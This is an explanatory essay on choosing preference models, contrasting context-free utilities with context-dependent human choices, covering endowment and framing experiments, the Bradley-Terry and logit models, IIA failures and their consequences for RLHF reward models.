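# Context-free utilities or actual human preferences: choosing a preference model

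## Two ways to model what a person prefers

A preference model is a rule that links the wants an analyst attributes to a person with the person's choices or ratings. Economists use such models to forecast demand and judge policies, decision analysts use them to choose on behalf of clients, and AI developers use them to turn people's opinions of chatbot answers into a training signal. In a context-free model, each option has a fixed value, however the question is asked and whatever other options are available. In a psychological model, the value, or the way it leads to a choice, can change with those circumstances, because people's choices do change with them in experiments.

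Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe one such experiment in *Anomalies*. They randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a university coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0.25 to $9.25. Choosers received nothing and said, for each amount, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. The gap between sellers and choosers is the puzzling one, since both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or money, and neither was richer than the other.

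Confusion about the procedure probably doesn't explain the reluctance to trade. In a companion experiment at Cornell, students first traded tokens with a cash value set by the experimenters, and the number of trades came within one of the prediction every time. The same students then traded mugs under nearly the same rules. The experimenters had given out the mugs at random, so about half of them, or 11, should have changed hands. The four rounds produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the reluctance to loss aversion, meaning that giving something up weighs more than getting it, roughly twice as much for modest sums.

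### What the number should stand for

Suppose someone has to give one of these students either a mug or $5 and cannot ask which the student prefers. The money is the better choice if the student values the mug at $3.12, and the mug is better if the student values it at $7.12. The giver therefore has to decide what the two figures measure before choosing.

Perhaps the mug has one true value for the student and the answers contain error. The experimenters assigned students to groups at random, so carelessness would have shifted both medians about equally and can't explain the gap between them. If so, sellers must overstate the value, choosers must understate it, or both, and the data don't show which. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, concede that being told you own a mug is a poor reason to double its value, but they find that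 this doesn't show whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low.

Alternatively, the mug has one value to a person who would lose it and another to a person who would gain it, and both groups reported accurately. A later study that Kahneman and colleagues recount gives this reading some support. Half of a class of 63 students received pens, and everyone later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, against 24 percent of the rest. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did. Owning a pen seems to make it painful to give up without making it more appealing. Whether that means two values or one value with a distortion depends on whether the pain is a real loss to the person or a passing reaction, which the study did not measure.

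The remaining possibility is that the student had no settled value for a mug until somebody asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic borrows a joke from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, as a person might report a body temperature, honestly but with some bias. The second calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks this view fits the evidence on preferences best. If he is right, the questions produced both $7.12 and $3.12, and a model that stores either figure is storing an effect of how the student was asked.

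### Preference, utility and context

Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody, concerns value, and ranks one thing against another. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes several everyday senses of the word, two of which matter a great deal for modelling. In the first, a choice ranking, Jill prefers soup to salad if she picks the soup when she knows she is choosing between them. In the second, a total comparative evaluation, she prefers soup if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks relevant. In the first sense, neither the sellers nor the choosers can have been wrong about the mug, because they preferred whatever they picked. In the second, which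 Hausman recommends to economists, people can choose mistakenly, so a choice is only evidence of a preference.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, higher for options the person prefers. Machine learning researchers call it a reward function. Economists once thought the number measured pleasure. Since the early twentieth century, most have treated it as a summary of the person's ranking, so giving the mug a higher utility than $5 just means that the person would rather have the mug.

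The choice set is the options a person is choosing among on one occasion. Context is everything about the occasion other than the option itself: the rest of the choice set, the wording, the order of presentation, the chooser's momentary state, and the reference point, which is the situation from which the person counts gains and losses. Sellers and choosers differed only in their reference point. Momentary state mattered in a workplace experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues retell. Workers picked a snack to be delivered a week later. With the delivery time held fixed, they picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier.

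A context-free utility is a function u(x) of the option x alone. A context-dependent utility, u(x; c), also depends on the context c. In the mug experiment, the median seller keeps the mug at a price of $5, which requires u(mug) > u($5), while the median chooser takes the $5, which requires u(mug) < u($5). No single function u(x) can meet both conditions, but u(x; c) can. Sellers were chosen at random, so a difference in taste between the groups is an unlikely explanation.

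AI researchers commonly use "context" to mean the prompt, the text a chatbot is answering. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a preference model as a function of a context and two actions, where the contexts are prompts and the actions are responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the word in the same way. Choice theorists would instead treat the prompt as part of the option. "Paris" is a good reply to a question about the capital of France and a bad reply to one about the capital of Spain, and a context-free reward function can score it differently in the two cases. The function would stop being context-free if its score for the same reply to the same question changed with the competing reply, the order on the screen, the wording of the instructions or the annotator's mood.

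### Predicting choices and acting on them

A descriptive preference model predicts what people will choose and is judged by its accuracy. A preference model can also serve as a normative standard for acting on someone's behalf, which no number of accurate forecasts can validate. Predicting the mug trades requires knowing who already has a mug, so a model without reference points will forecast badly. It is harder for a friend choosing between a mug and $5 on a student's behalf to decide whether the student's position is a reason to treat her differently.

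Economists have long used one theory to describe both how people should choose and how they do choose. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, begins with the usual defences of this practice: people pursue their goals effectively, especially when they have incentives and a chance to learn; competition favours the rational; and the axioms of rational choice are so appealing that a theory built on them should describe behaviour tolerably well. The paper's case against the practice rests on invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. In one study, respondents compared surgery with radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, others that 10 of 100 die. Radiation was favoured by 18 percent of those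 given the survival figures and 44 percent of those given the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

Theorists had responded to earlier violations of their axioms by weakening the axioms, so that a looser theory could still both describe and prescribe choices. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this remedy fails for invariance. A theory that keeps invariance mispredicts the lung cancer answers, while one that drops it permits opposite treatments for identical facts, which nobody wants from advice. They therefore conclude that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". The argument is persuasive where two descriptions plainly convey the same information. It applies to the mugs only with the further premise that having owned a thing for a few minutes is merely a matter of description.

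The same two readings appear in machine learning. Suppose a preference model gives response A a 0.7 probability of beating response B. Formenti and colleagues note that, read descriptively, this is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. They argue that, read normatively, it should be a single decision maker's degree of belief that she prefers A. The same number can therefore represent either disagreement among annotators or one person's uncertainty about her own preference.

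### Three combinations in use

Prediction and action can each have their own preference model. Three combinations are in use: a context-free model for both, a psychological model for both, and a psychological model for prediction with a context-free model for action.

Decision analysis traditionally relied on a context-free model, expected utility theory, in which a rational person ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. An analyst would ask a patient about hypothetical gambles over states of health, calculate the patient's utilities by assuming the answers obeyed the theory, and then apply the theory to those utilities to recommend a treatment. But Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) report in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* that different ways of asking produced systematically different utilities where the theory required identical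 ones.

Their remedy is the mixed combination. They use prospect theory to interpret the answers and expected utility to choose the treatment. Prospect theory is a psychological model in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily and distort probabilities. Infante and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a physician who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers as a guide. The physician estimates how far loss aversion and distorted probabilities shaped the answers, removes both effects, and acts on what remains. In an experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancy between two standard ways of asking. This is good evidence that prospect theory interprets the answers correctly, but it cannot show that the patient, once awake, would want expected utility to govern the decision.

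AI developers face the same question when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a wider gap between two scores means annotators are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

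This pipeline uses context-free utilities both when fitting the reward model and when training on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that fitting the reward model is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable, then use those scores as the training target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates the two commitments involved: that human behaviour roughly maximises a utility function, and that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of the preferences this function represents. Developers can take on both commitments just by using the method, without stating either.

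Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, identifies the further assumption that people would make the same judgments under other framings and ways of asking, so one annotation per pair is enough. Wu had 50 online participants choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On 200 occasions, the justification page secretly showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants missed 91 percent of the swaps, and many praised the text they had just rejected. This casts doubt on the idea that annotators consult a firm ranking, but does not prove they had none. The page did not show the two responses side by side, the texts were unfamiliar, and some justifications still matched the original choice, so poor memory for the text explains part of the result.

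Using a psychological model for both jobs is rarer, but Kahneman–Tversky Optimization does so in AI training. Raheja and Pochhi describe the method as replacing comparisons with labels of "good" or "bad" for single responses, and as building an asymmetry modelled on loss aversion into the training objective. An assumption about how people judge gains and losses therefore affects what the chatbot learns to do. A designer who regards loss aversion as a bias would want to remove it from that objective.

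Choosing among these combinations takes several steps. The natural first step is to fit a context-free utility to people's choices and see where it fails. The next is to test directly whether the choices change with context. If they do, the analyst needs a model of how people actually choose, and must decide which context effects count as mistakes before using statistics to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Even if the analyst can separate the two cleanly, they must still decide whether to act on people's actual preferences or on idealised ones, the preferences people would have with better information and clearer thinking. For AI developers, this is the question of what to train a system to satisfy. Choosing a preference model for a particular job requires answers to all of these questions.

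## Fitting a context-free utility to choices, and how the fit fails

Fitting a context-free utility starts with a record of choices. Each entry lists the options a person had and the one they chose. The most common design has two options per entry. To turn the record into one number per option, the analyst needs a rule that links the numbers to choices. People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so the rule has to give the probability of each choice.

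### From choices to scores

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed such a rule in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options join or leave the choice set. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose someone picks tea three times as often as coffee when those are the only drinks. If juice is added to the menu, the person will still pick tea three times as often as coffee, because juice can take choices away from both only in proportion.

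IIA is enough to produce the numbers. Assume that every option has some chance of winning, however small. Take one option as a benchmark, say coffee, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over coffee. Under IIA these odds hold in every choice set, so the odds of x over y must always be v(x)/v(y). The probabilities within a choice set S add up to one, which means that the probability of choosing x is v(x) divided by the sum of v over everything in S. Writing u(x) for the natural logarithm of v(x) gives the logit formula:

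P(x from S) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), with the sum running over every option y in S.

For two options it simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Economists usually derive the same formula by assuming that each option has a fixed utility plus a random term, and that a person takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses this approach to train language models on choices among several responses. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) interpret the random term as a difference in taste between people. For example, a recipe has a nominal desirability, and each diner adds a personal liking for it. Luce, however, was describing a single person whose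 choices vary. Both interpretations give the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show whether the variation in the data comes from differences between people or from variation in each person's choices.

Conversely, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the logit is the only random-utility model of this kind that satisfies IIA. Anyone who fits a logit therefore assumes IIA, knowingly or not.

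To fit the model by maximum likelihood, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gives to the recorded choices, and finds the utilities that maximise this sum. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 70 choose A. If p is the model's probability that A wins, the log-likelihood is 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. A's utility must then exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot developer maximises the same quantity by adjusting the parameters of the reward model, which computes u from the text of the prompt and response.

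Now suppose that B also beats C 70 percent of the time, and that nobody has compared A with C. A scores 0.85 higher than B, and B scores 0.85 higher than C, so A scores about 1.69 higher than C and the model predicts that A beats C 84.5 percent of the time. We can also multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that in any smooth pairwise model based on score differences, the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the third, though the 84.5 percent figure is specific to Bradley–Terry.

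The fit depends only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, so the data can show that people prefer A to B, but not whether either is good. In chatbot training, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without affecting the fit. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, that doesn't mean people like the poem more.

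The size of a difference in reward can be measured only relative to the noise in the choices. Two annotators may both choose A 70 percent of the time even though one cares much more and judges more erratically. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise level vary between annotators. The method has to restrict how the noise varies, because otherwise the noise level and the difference in reward could not be told apart.

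### What the formula assumes

The model puts everything that matters about an option on a single scale. When an analyst pools many people's answers, the model also uses the same scale for all of them.

A context-free utility model allows no cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model predicts that A beats C by a wider margin than either of those. Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences do form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. An analyst who looked only at the scores would conclude that people are indifferent, even though they have clear preferences. Some models of choice allow cycles, but they don't place all the options on a single scale.

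The model assumes that how often people choose the lower-scored of two options depends only on the gap between the scores, and not on how easy the options are to compare. Suppose people split evenly between a mug and a pen, and 52 percent choose the mug when there is a dollar inside it. The dollar has then raised the mug's score very little, so the model predicts that only 52 percent of people would choose the mug with the dollar over the same mug without it, when in reality almost everybody would.

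The remaining assumption, IIA, has caused the most trouble in chatbot training. All of these assumptions are about what people do, not what a reasonable person ought to do.

### Why the model is popular anyway

The main attraction of a context-free utility is that it leaves few parameters to estimate. With a hundred options, an analyst with no model would have to estimate a probability for each of 4,950 pairs, while Bradley–Terry needs only 99 utility differences. Comparisons that form a connected chain are enough to place every option on the scale, and the logit formula then predicts choices from any menu. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that picking the better of two answers is also simpler for annotators than ranking many or writing a model answer.

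Predicting preferences between unseen pairs is almost essential in RLHF, because a chatbot in training keeps producing responses that no annotator has read, and a reward model can score them all. The scores also give the optimiser a single quantity to increase, whereas with cyclic preferences there may be no response that beats all the others.

When preferences are strong, however, an error too small to notice on the training data can greatly change the prediction for an unseen pair. Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which option i beats k 99 percent of the time and k beats j only 2 percent of the time. Two reward models trained on these data might learn 99.99 percent and 98.01 percent for the first pair, each within one percent of the correct figure. For i against j, the Bradley–Terry formula then gives about 99.5 percent for the first model (the paper prints 96) and 50 percent for the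 second.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with IIA using three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly, and a logit model gives the two messages equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it gets the same score. With all three on offer, the model predicts that each will receive a third of the choices, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

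Real dog lovers would keep choosing "dog", so its share would stay at a half, while the cat lovers would split evenly between the other two options, which would get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" would rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA forbids. The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. In the version that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues retell, half of the passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and IIA implies that two thirds will prefer red once two companies run red buses. Transport planners can often spot duplicate options, but in text, nearly every message has countless others that say practically the same thing.

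When developers fit the model to choices from larger sets, its prediction error also gets into the scores. Xu and colleagues take a population in which 60 percent like one kind of message and 40 percent like another. Everyone sees the same three messages, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority has no preference between its two messages and divides evenly, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The logit model can match these shares exactly, but only by scoring the minority's message ln(4/3), or about 0.29, above the others. A chatbot trained to maximise the score will produce the message that 60 percent of people like less. If the annotators had seen just one message of each kind, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's message would have scored higher.

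The paper also works out when this happens in general. Suppose a language model writes the options, and each has probability ζ of being the majority's kind. With k options per query and unlimited data, training favours the minority whenever the majority's share of the population is smaller than

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

F is the average fraction of options that are of the majority's kind, among queries that contain both kinds of message. It is therefore the share of choices those options would win if people picked at random. A model that assumes IIA gives all options equal scores when people pick at random, so if the majority's messages make up 66 percent of the options but win 60 percent of the choices, it gives them below-average scores.

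For a base rate of ζ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.50 with two options, so any majority prevails. The threshold rises to 0.60 with three options and 0.66 with four, and approaches 0.80 as more options are added. A 60 percent majority exactly meets the threshold with three options and loses with four. A language model that already writes mostly what the majority wants makes the problem worse, because it fills the queries with near-duplicates that split the majority's vote.

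Xu and colleagues then tested a reward model of practical size. They asked two OpenAI chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The two training sets had 800 queries each. Every query had one GPT-3.5 response, along with one GPT-4 response in the first set and three in the second. In both sets, annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time. They trained a reward model on each set, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on two responses per query picked the preferred response about 70 percent of the time. With four responses per query, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

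The reversal follows from the arithmetic. GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the options in the larger queries, and its responses were chosen 70 percent of the time. Each of its three responses was therefore chosen about 23 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the single response from GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, following an instruction to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. The researchers built the mixed population into the data, chose the lopsided ratio of responses, and reported a single prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a real reward model will learn this error when the data contain it, but it doesn't show how often data from human annotators contain it.

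### How far pairs protect against the problem

The usual RLHF pipeline shows annotators two responses at a time, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" there. They suggest that developers who collect choices from larger sets could convert those choices into pairs, but warn that this may have flaws of its own.

Whether the conversion helps depends on what the annotators report. If they name only their favourite, the developer might record it as beating each of the others. In the example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the minority's message then beats a given majority message in 40 percent of queries and loses to it in 30 percent, so the fitted scores are exactly as wrong as before. Full rankings would help, because the majority would place both of its messages above the minority's. Fitting successive logit choices to those rankings gives the right order, although it gives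 a majority message a 67 percent chance of beating the minority's when the true figure is 60 percent.

Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a chatbot reflect the spread of opinion, so if the population splits 60–40, the chatbot should produce the majority's kind of message 60 percent of the time. The method uses the chatbot's log-probability for a message as that message's reward. Xu and colleagues show that if there are 10 possible messages of the majority's kind and n of the minority's, the trained chatbot produces the majority's kind with probability 15/(15 + n), ignoring the method's penalty for drifting from the original model. That is 60 percent when n is 10 and 13 percent when n is 100. They expect the method to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

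The standard method can also fail with pairs, as Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025. They construct a population of three groups, with 40, 30 and 30 percent of the people. The first group ranks three options a > b > c, the second c > a > b, and the third b > c > a. Each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the probability that a random person prefers the row's option to the column's, and then the row's total before and after the dataset gains an exact copy of c.

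| | over a | over b | over c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The totals matter because, when every pair appears equally often, the standard fit ranks options by their average win rate against the other options in the dataset. In voting theory this is the Borda count. Before the copying, a has the highest total and gets the highest score. Copying c adds an opponent that usually loses to b and usually beats a, so b moves to the top. The ranking changes even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b and no annotator saw more than two options at once.

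*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF with two options settled on the one that the majority preferred. After a third option was added to the dataset, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the less popular of the original two.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that closely resemble others. Each option's weight is the fraction of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other option, so two near-duplicates share the weight that one of them would have had alone. They tested this on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the averages barely changed.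 The researchers note that the case study doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice. The method also needs a measure of similarity between texts, and what counts as a duplicate depends on that measure.

The contents of a dataset can affect the result even without duplicates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, and this effect persists with infinitely many comparisons. In another example from the paper, one group strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but the fit puts medium first because medium wins just over half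 of its comparisons.

They found the same pattern with estimates from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated the ranking that pooled comparisons would produce. None of the three groups ranked the winning answer first, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared was enough to change the winner. The comparisons were hypothetical, because Pew had asked people only for their own answer.

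### Information that pairs leave out

Anonymous comparisons from a mixed population do not determine its average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with two options and two groups of equal size. Suppose 33 percent of all answers favour a over b. Everybody may mildly prefer b, or half the people may be nearly certain to choose b while the other half mildly prefer a. The data would look the same, but the average utility of b can be far higher in the second case. Even with better data, such an average treats one unit of noise as worth the same to everybody, which gives people with steadier judgment more weight.

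Shirali and colleagues show that when the data record who gave each answer, even a second comparison from the same annotator allows a first-order correction towards the average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) starts from the same finding, that pooled comparisons yield the Borda ranking instead of average utility, and uses response times to recover the missing strength of preference. The method assumes that people decide quickly when one option is much better for them and slowly when the two are close.

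Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use response times, to help a reward model adapt to a new person from a few examples. They describe adaptation from comparisons alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. If a single known person follows a Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood will recover the utilities from enough varied comparisons by that person. Response times look more useful when answers are few or anonymous, provided that answers are slow because the options are close in utility, not because the texts are long or the person was interrupted.

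Developers can also ask annotators to rank more than two responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for this that the developers of the early Starling chatbots used. It relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, first of the best response overall, then of the best of those that remain, and so on. This uses more of what annotators know, but each choice is still assumed to satisfy IIA.

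Cherapanamjeri and colleagues drop IIA by letting a person's utilities for different options be correlated, so that somebody who likes one film is more likely to enjoy its sequel. They prove that pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations. In the simplest case, all options are equally popular on average, and people split evenly on every pair whether those who like the first option love the second or hate it. Choices of the best of three do reveal the correlations. Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar result that types of annotator can be identified from rankings of three or more responses but not from pairs.

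On real data, the correlated model was only slightly more accurate than the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others, with data on sushi, jokes and films. On one sushi dataset, the correlated model was right 68 percent of the time and the logit 66 percent. On most of the other datasets they were about equally accurate, because some items were more popular than others and both models captured that. When the researchers used the models to choose the best two kinds of sushi for a menu, the logit's menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which are both popular but appeal to much the same people. The correlated model's menu had sea urchin, which divides opinion, in place of the fatty tuna, and more people found their favourite on it. A context-free fit can therefore predict individual choices almost as well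 as a richer model and still lead to worse decisions about what to offer.

### Mixed populations and context-dependent people

In the pet example, each person has a context-free utility. However many messages are on the list, a dog lover gives "dog" a value of 1 and the other two messages 0, while a cat lover gives "dog" 0 and the other two 1. IIA fails only when the analyst pools the two groups. Shirali and colleagues point out that Luce's theory was about individuals, and prove that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model.

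The earlier example with A, B and C can also show this. Suppose half the population chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, while the other half is indifferent among all three. Overall, A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, just as before. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first half must choose A over C about 98.8 percent of the time. The indifferent half splits evenly, so the overall figure is about 74 percent. A single model fitted to the first two results would wrongly predict 84.5 percent, even though every person satisfies all of its assumptions.

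A failed test of IIA on pooled data therefore doesn't show that individuals are context-dependent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite work from 2016 that found violations in many datasets. Such violations could come from varied tastes, from people whose valuations shift with the choice set, or from both. If tastes vary, the analyst can estimate separate context-free utilities for different people or groups, then decide how to combine them. But if one person's valuation of an option changes with the alternatives, dividing the population more finely won't remove the violations.

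Passing a test can also mislead. A dataset of only pairs cannot show whether adding a third option would change people's choices, since no annotator saw one. The analyst can check whether the odds multiply as Bradley–Terry requires, but mixed populations fail that check too.

Following one person through repeated choices removes differences between people but not differences between occasions. Someone who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home will produce the same pattern as a population where some people want brief answers and others want long ones. That person's utility depends on their momentary state, which is a form of context, but it need not depend on the other options.

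Pooled data can still rule out a mixture of fixed tastes in some cases. If a person's utilities are fixed, adding an option can make them switch to the new option but never from one old option to another. An old option's share therefore cannot rise, however varied the population is. The pet example is consistent with this rule, since adding "feline" reduces the share of "cat" and leaves the share of "dog" unchanged. The decoy effect violates the rule, because adding a third option increases the share of one of the original two.

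## Testing whether choices depend on context

Someone with context-free utilities should make the same choices, apart from chance, when offered the same options in another setting. Most datasets can't be used to test this because they contain only one answer per person to one version of each question. The analyst has to ask the same people again, changing one thing at a time. A sensible order is to repeat the question unchanged, swap the order of the options, reword the question, ask for a different kind of answer, and then add or remove an option. The unchanged repeat comes first because people's answers vary even when the question stays the same, and the analyst has to distinguish a context effect from that variation.

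### Repeating the question

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 70 choose A. A week later they choose again, with the same totals. If 70 of them always prefer A and 30 always prefer B, nobody has switched. If each person chooses A with probability 0.7 each time, about 49 people choose A twice, 9 choose B twice and 42 switch. The totals are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs repeated answers from the same people to tell whether preferences differ between people or each person's choices vary.

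Switching alone is not evidence against a context-free utility, because a fixed utility with a random term predicts those 42 switches. It also predicts that switching will be rare when one option is much better. If people choose A 95 percent of the time, fewer than 10 in 100 will switch. Someone who answers at random even when the better option is obvious probably has no opinion or isn't reading. When the options are close, random answers could equally come from someone who has thought about both and likes them the same.

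Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no view but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A simple check is to add a "don't know" option, which can greatly change the distribution of answers.

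In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies that people rated on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57 percent of the cases, mostly ratings of greetings and factual answers, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the swings. They classed another 32 percent as constructed preferences, which people form while answering. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Most of the remaining cases seemed to result from careless reading.

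These percentages describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings, so they relied on the content to separate them. PRISM participants also rated replies during live conversations, often alongside replies from other models. A rater might give a plain greeting 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one because they have an opinion that depends on the choice set.

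The broader count in the paper is harder to interpret. Among 683 pairs of similar items that the same PRISM participant had rated, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, and a participant can consistently give different scores to different replies. An appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two counts.

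Building repeats into a new dataset avoids most of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't just remember their answer. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Swapping the order

The next test swaps the positions of the same two options. Suppose A wins 80 percent of the time on the left and 50 percent on the right. In log-odds, A's lead is 1.39 on the left and 0 on the right. If being on the left adds a constant to an option's score, that constant is half the difference between these leads, about 0.69. A's own advantage over B is their average, also about 0.69, so A would win two thirds of the time without the position effect.

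An analyst who always put A on the left would overestimate its appeal. Randomising the sides, as Wu did when comparing chatbot responses, prevents that. But it doesn't make any individual answer more reliable, because some people who chose A would have chosen B if the sides had been reversed.

Wu recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and many described differences in quality that didn't exist. The experiment shows that position can decide a choice between identical options, but not that it would outweigh a real difference, such as a hole in the stocking. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that an annotator whose answers depend on order may be settling for the first acceptable option, which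 would be a fault in how the person did the task and little evidence of their values.

### Rewording the question

To test wording, an analyst can give two random groups the same question in different words, as in the lung cancer study. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain option. The other group saw the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. In that group, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

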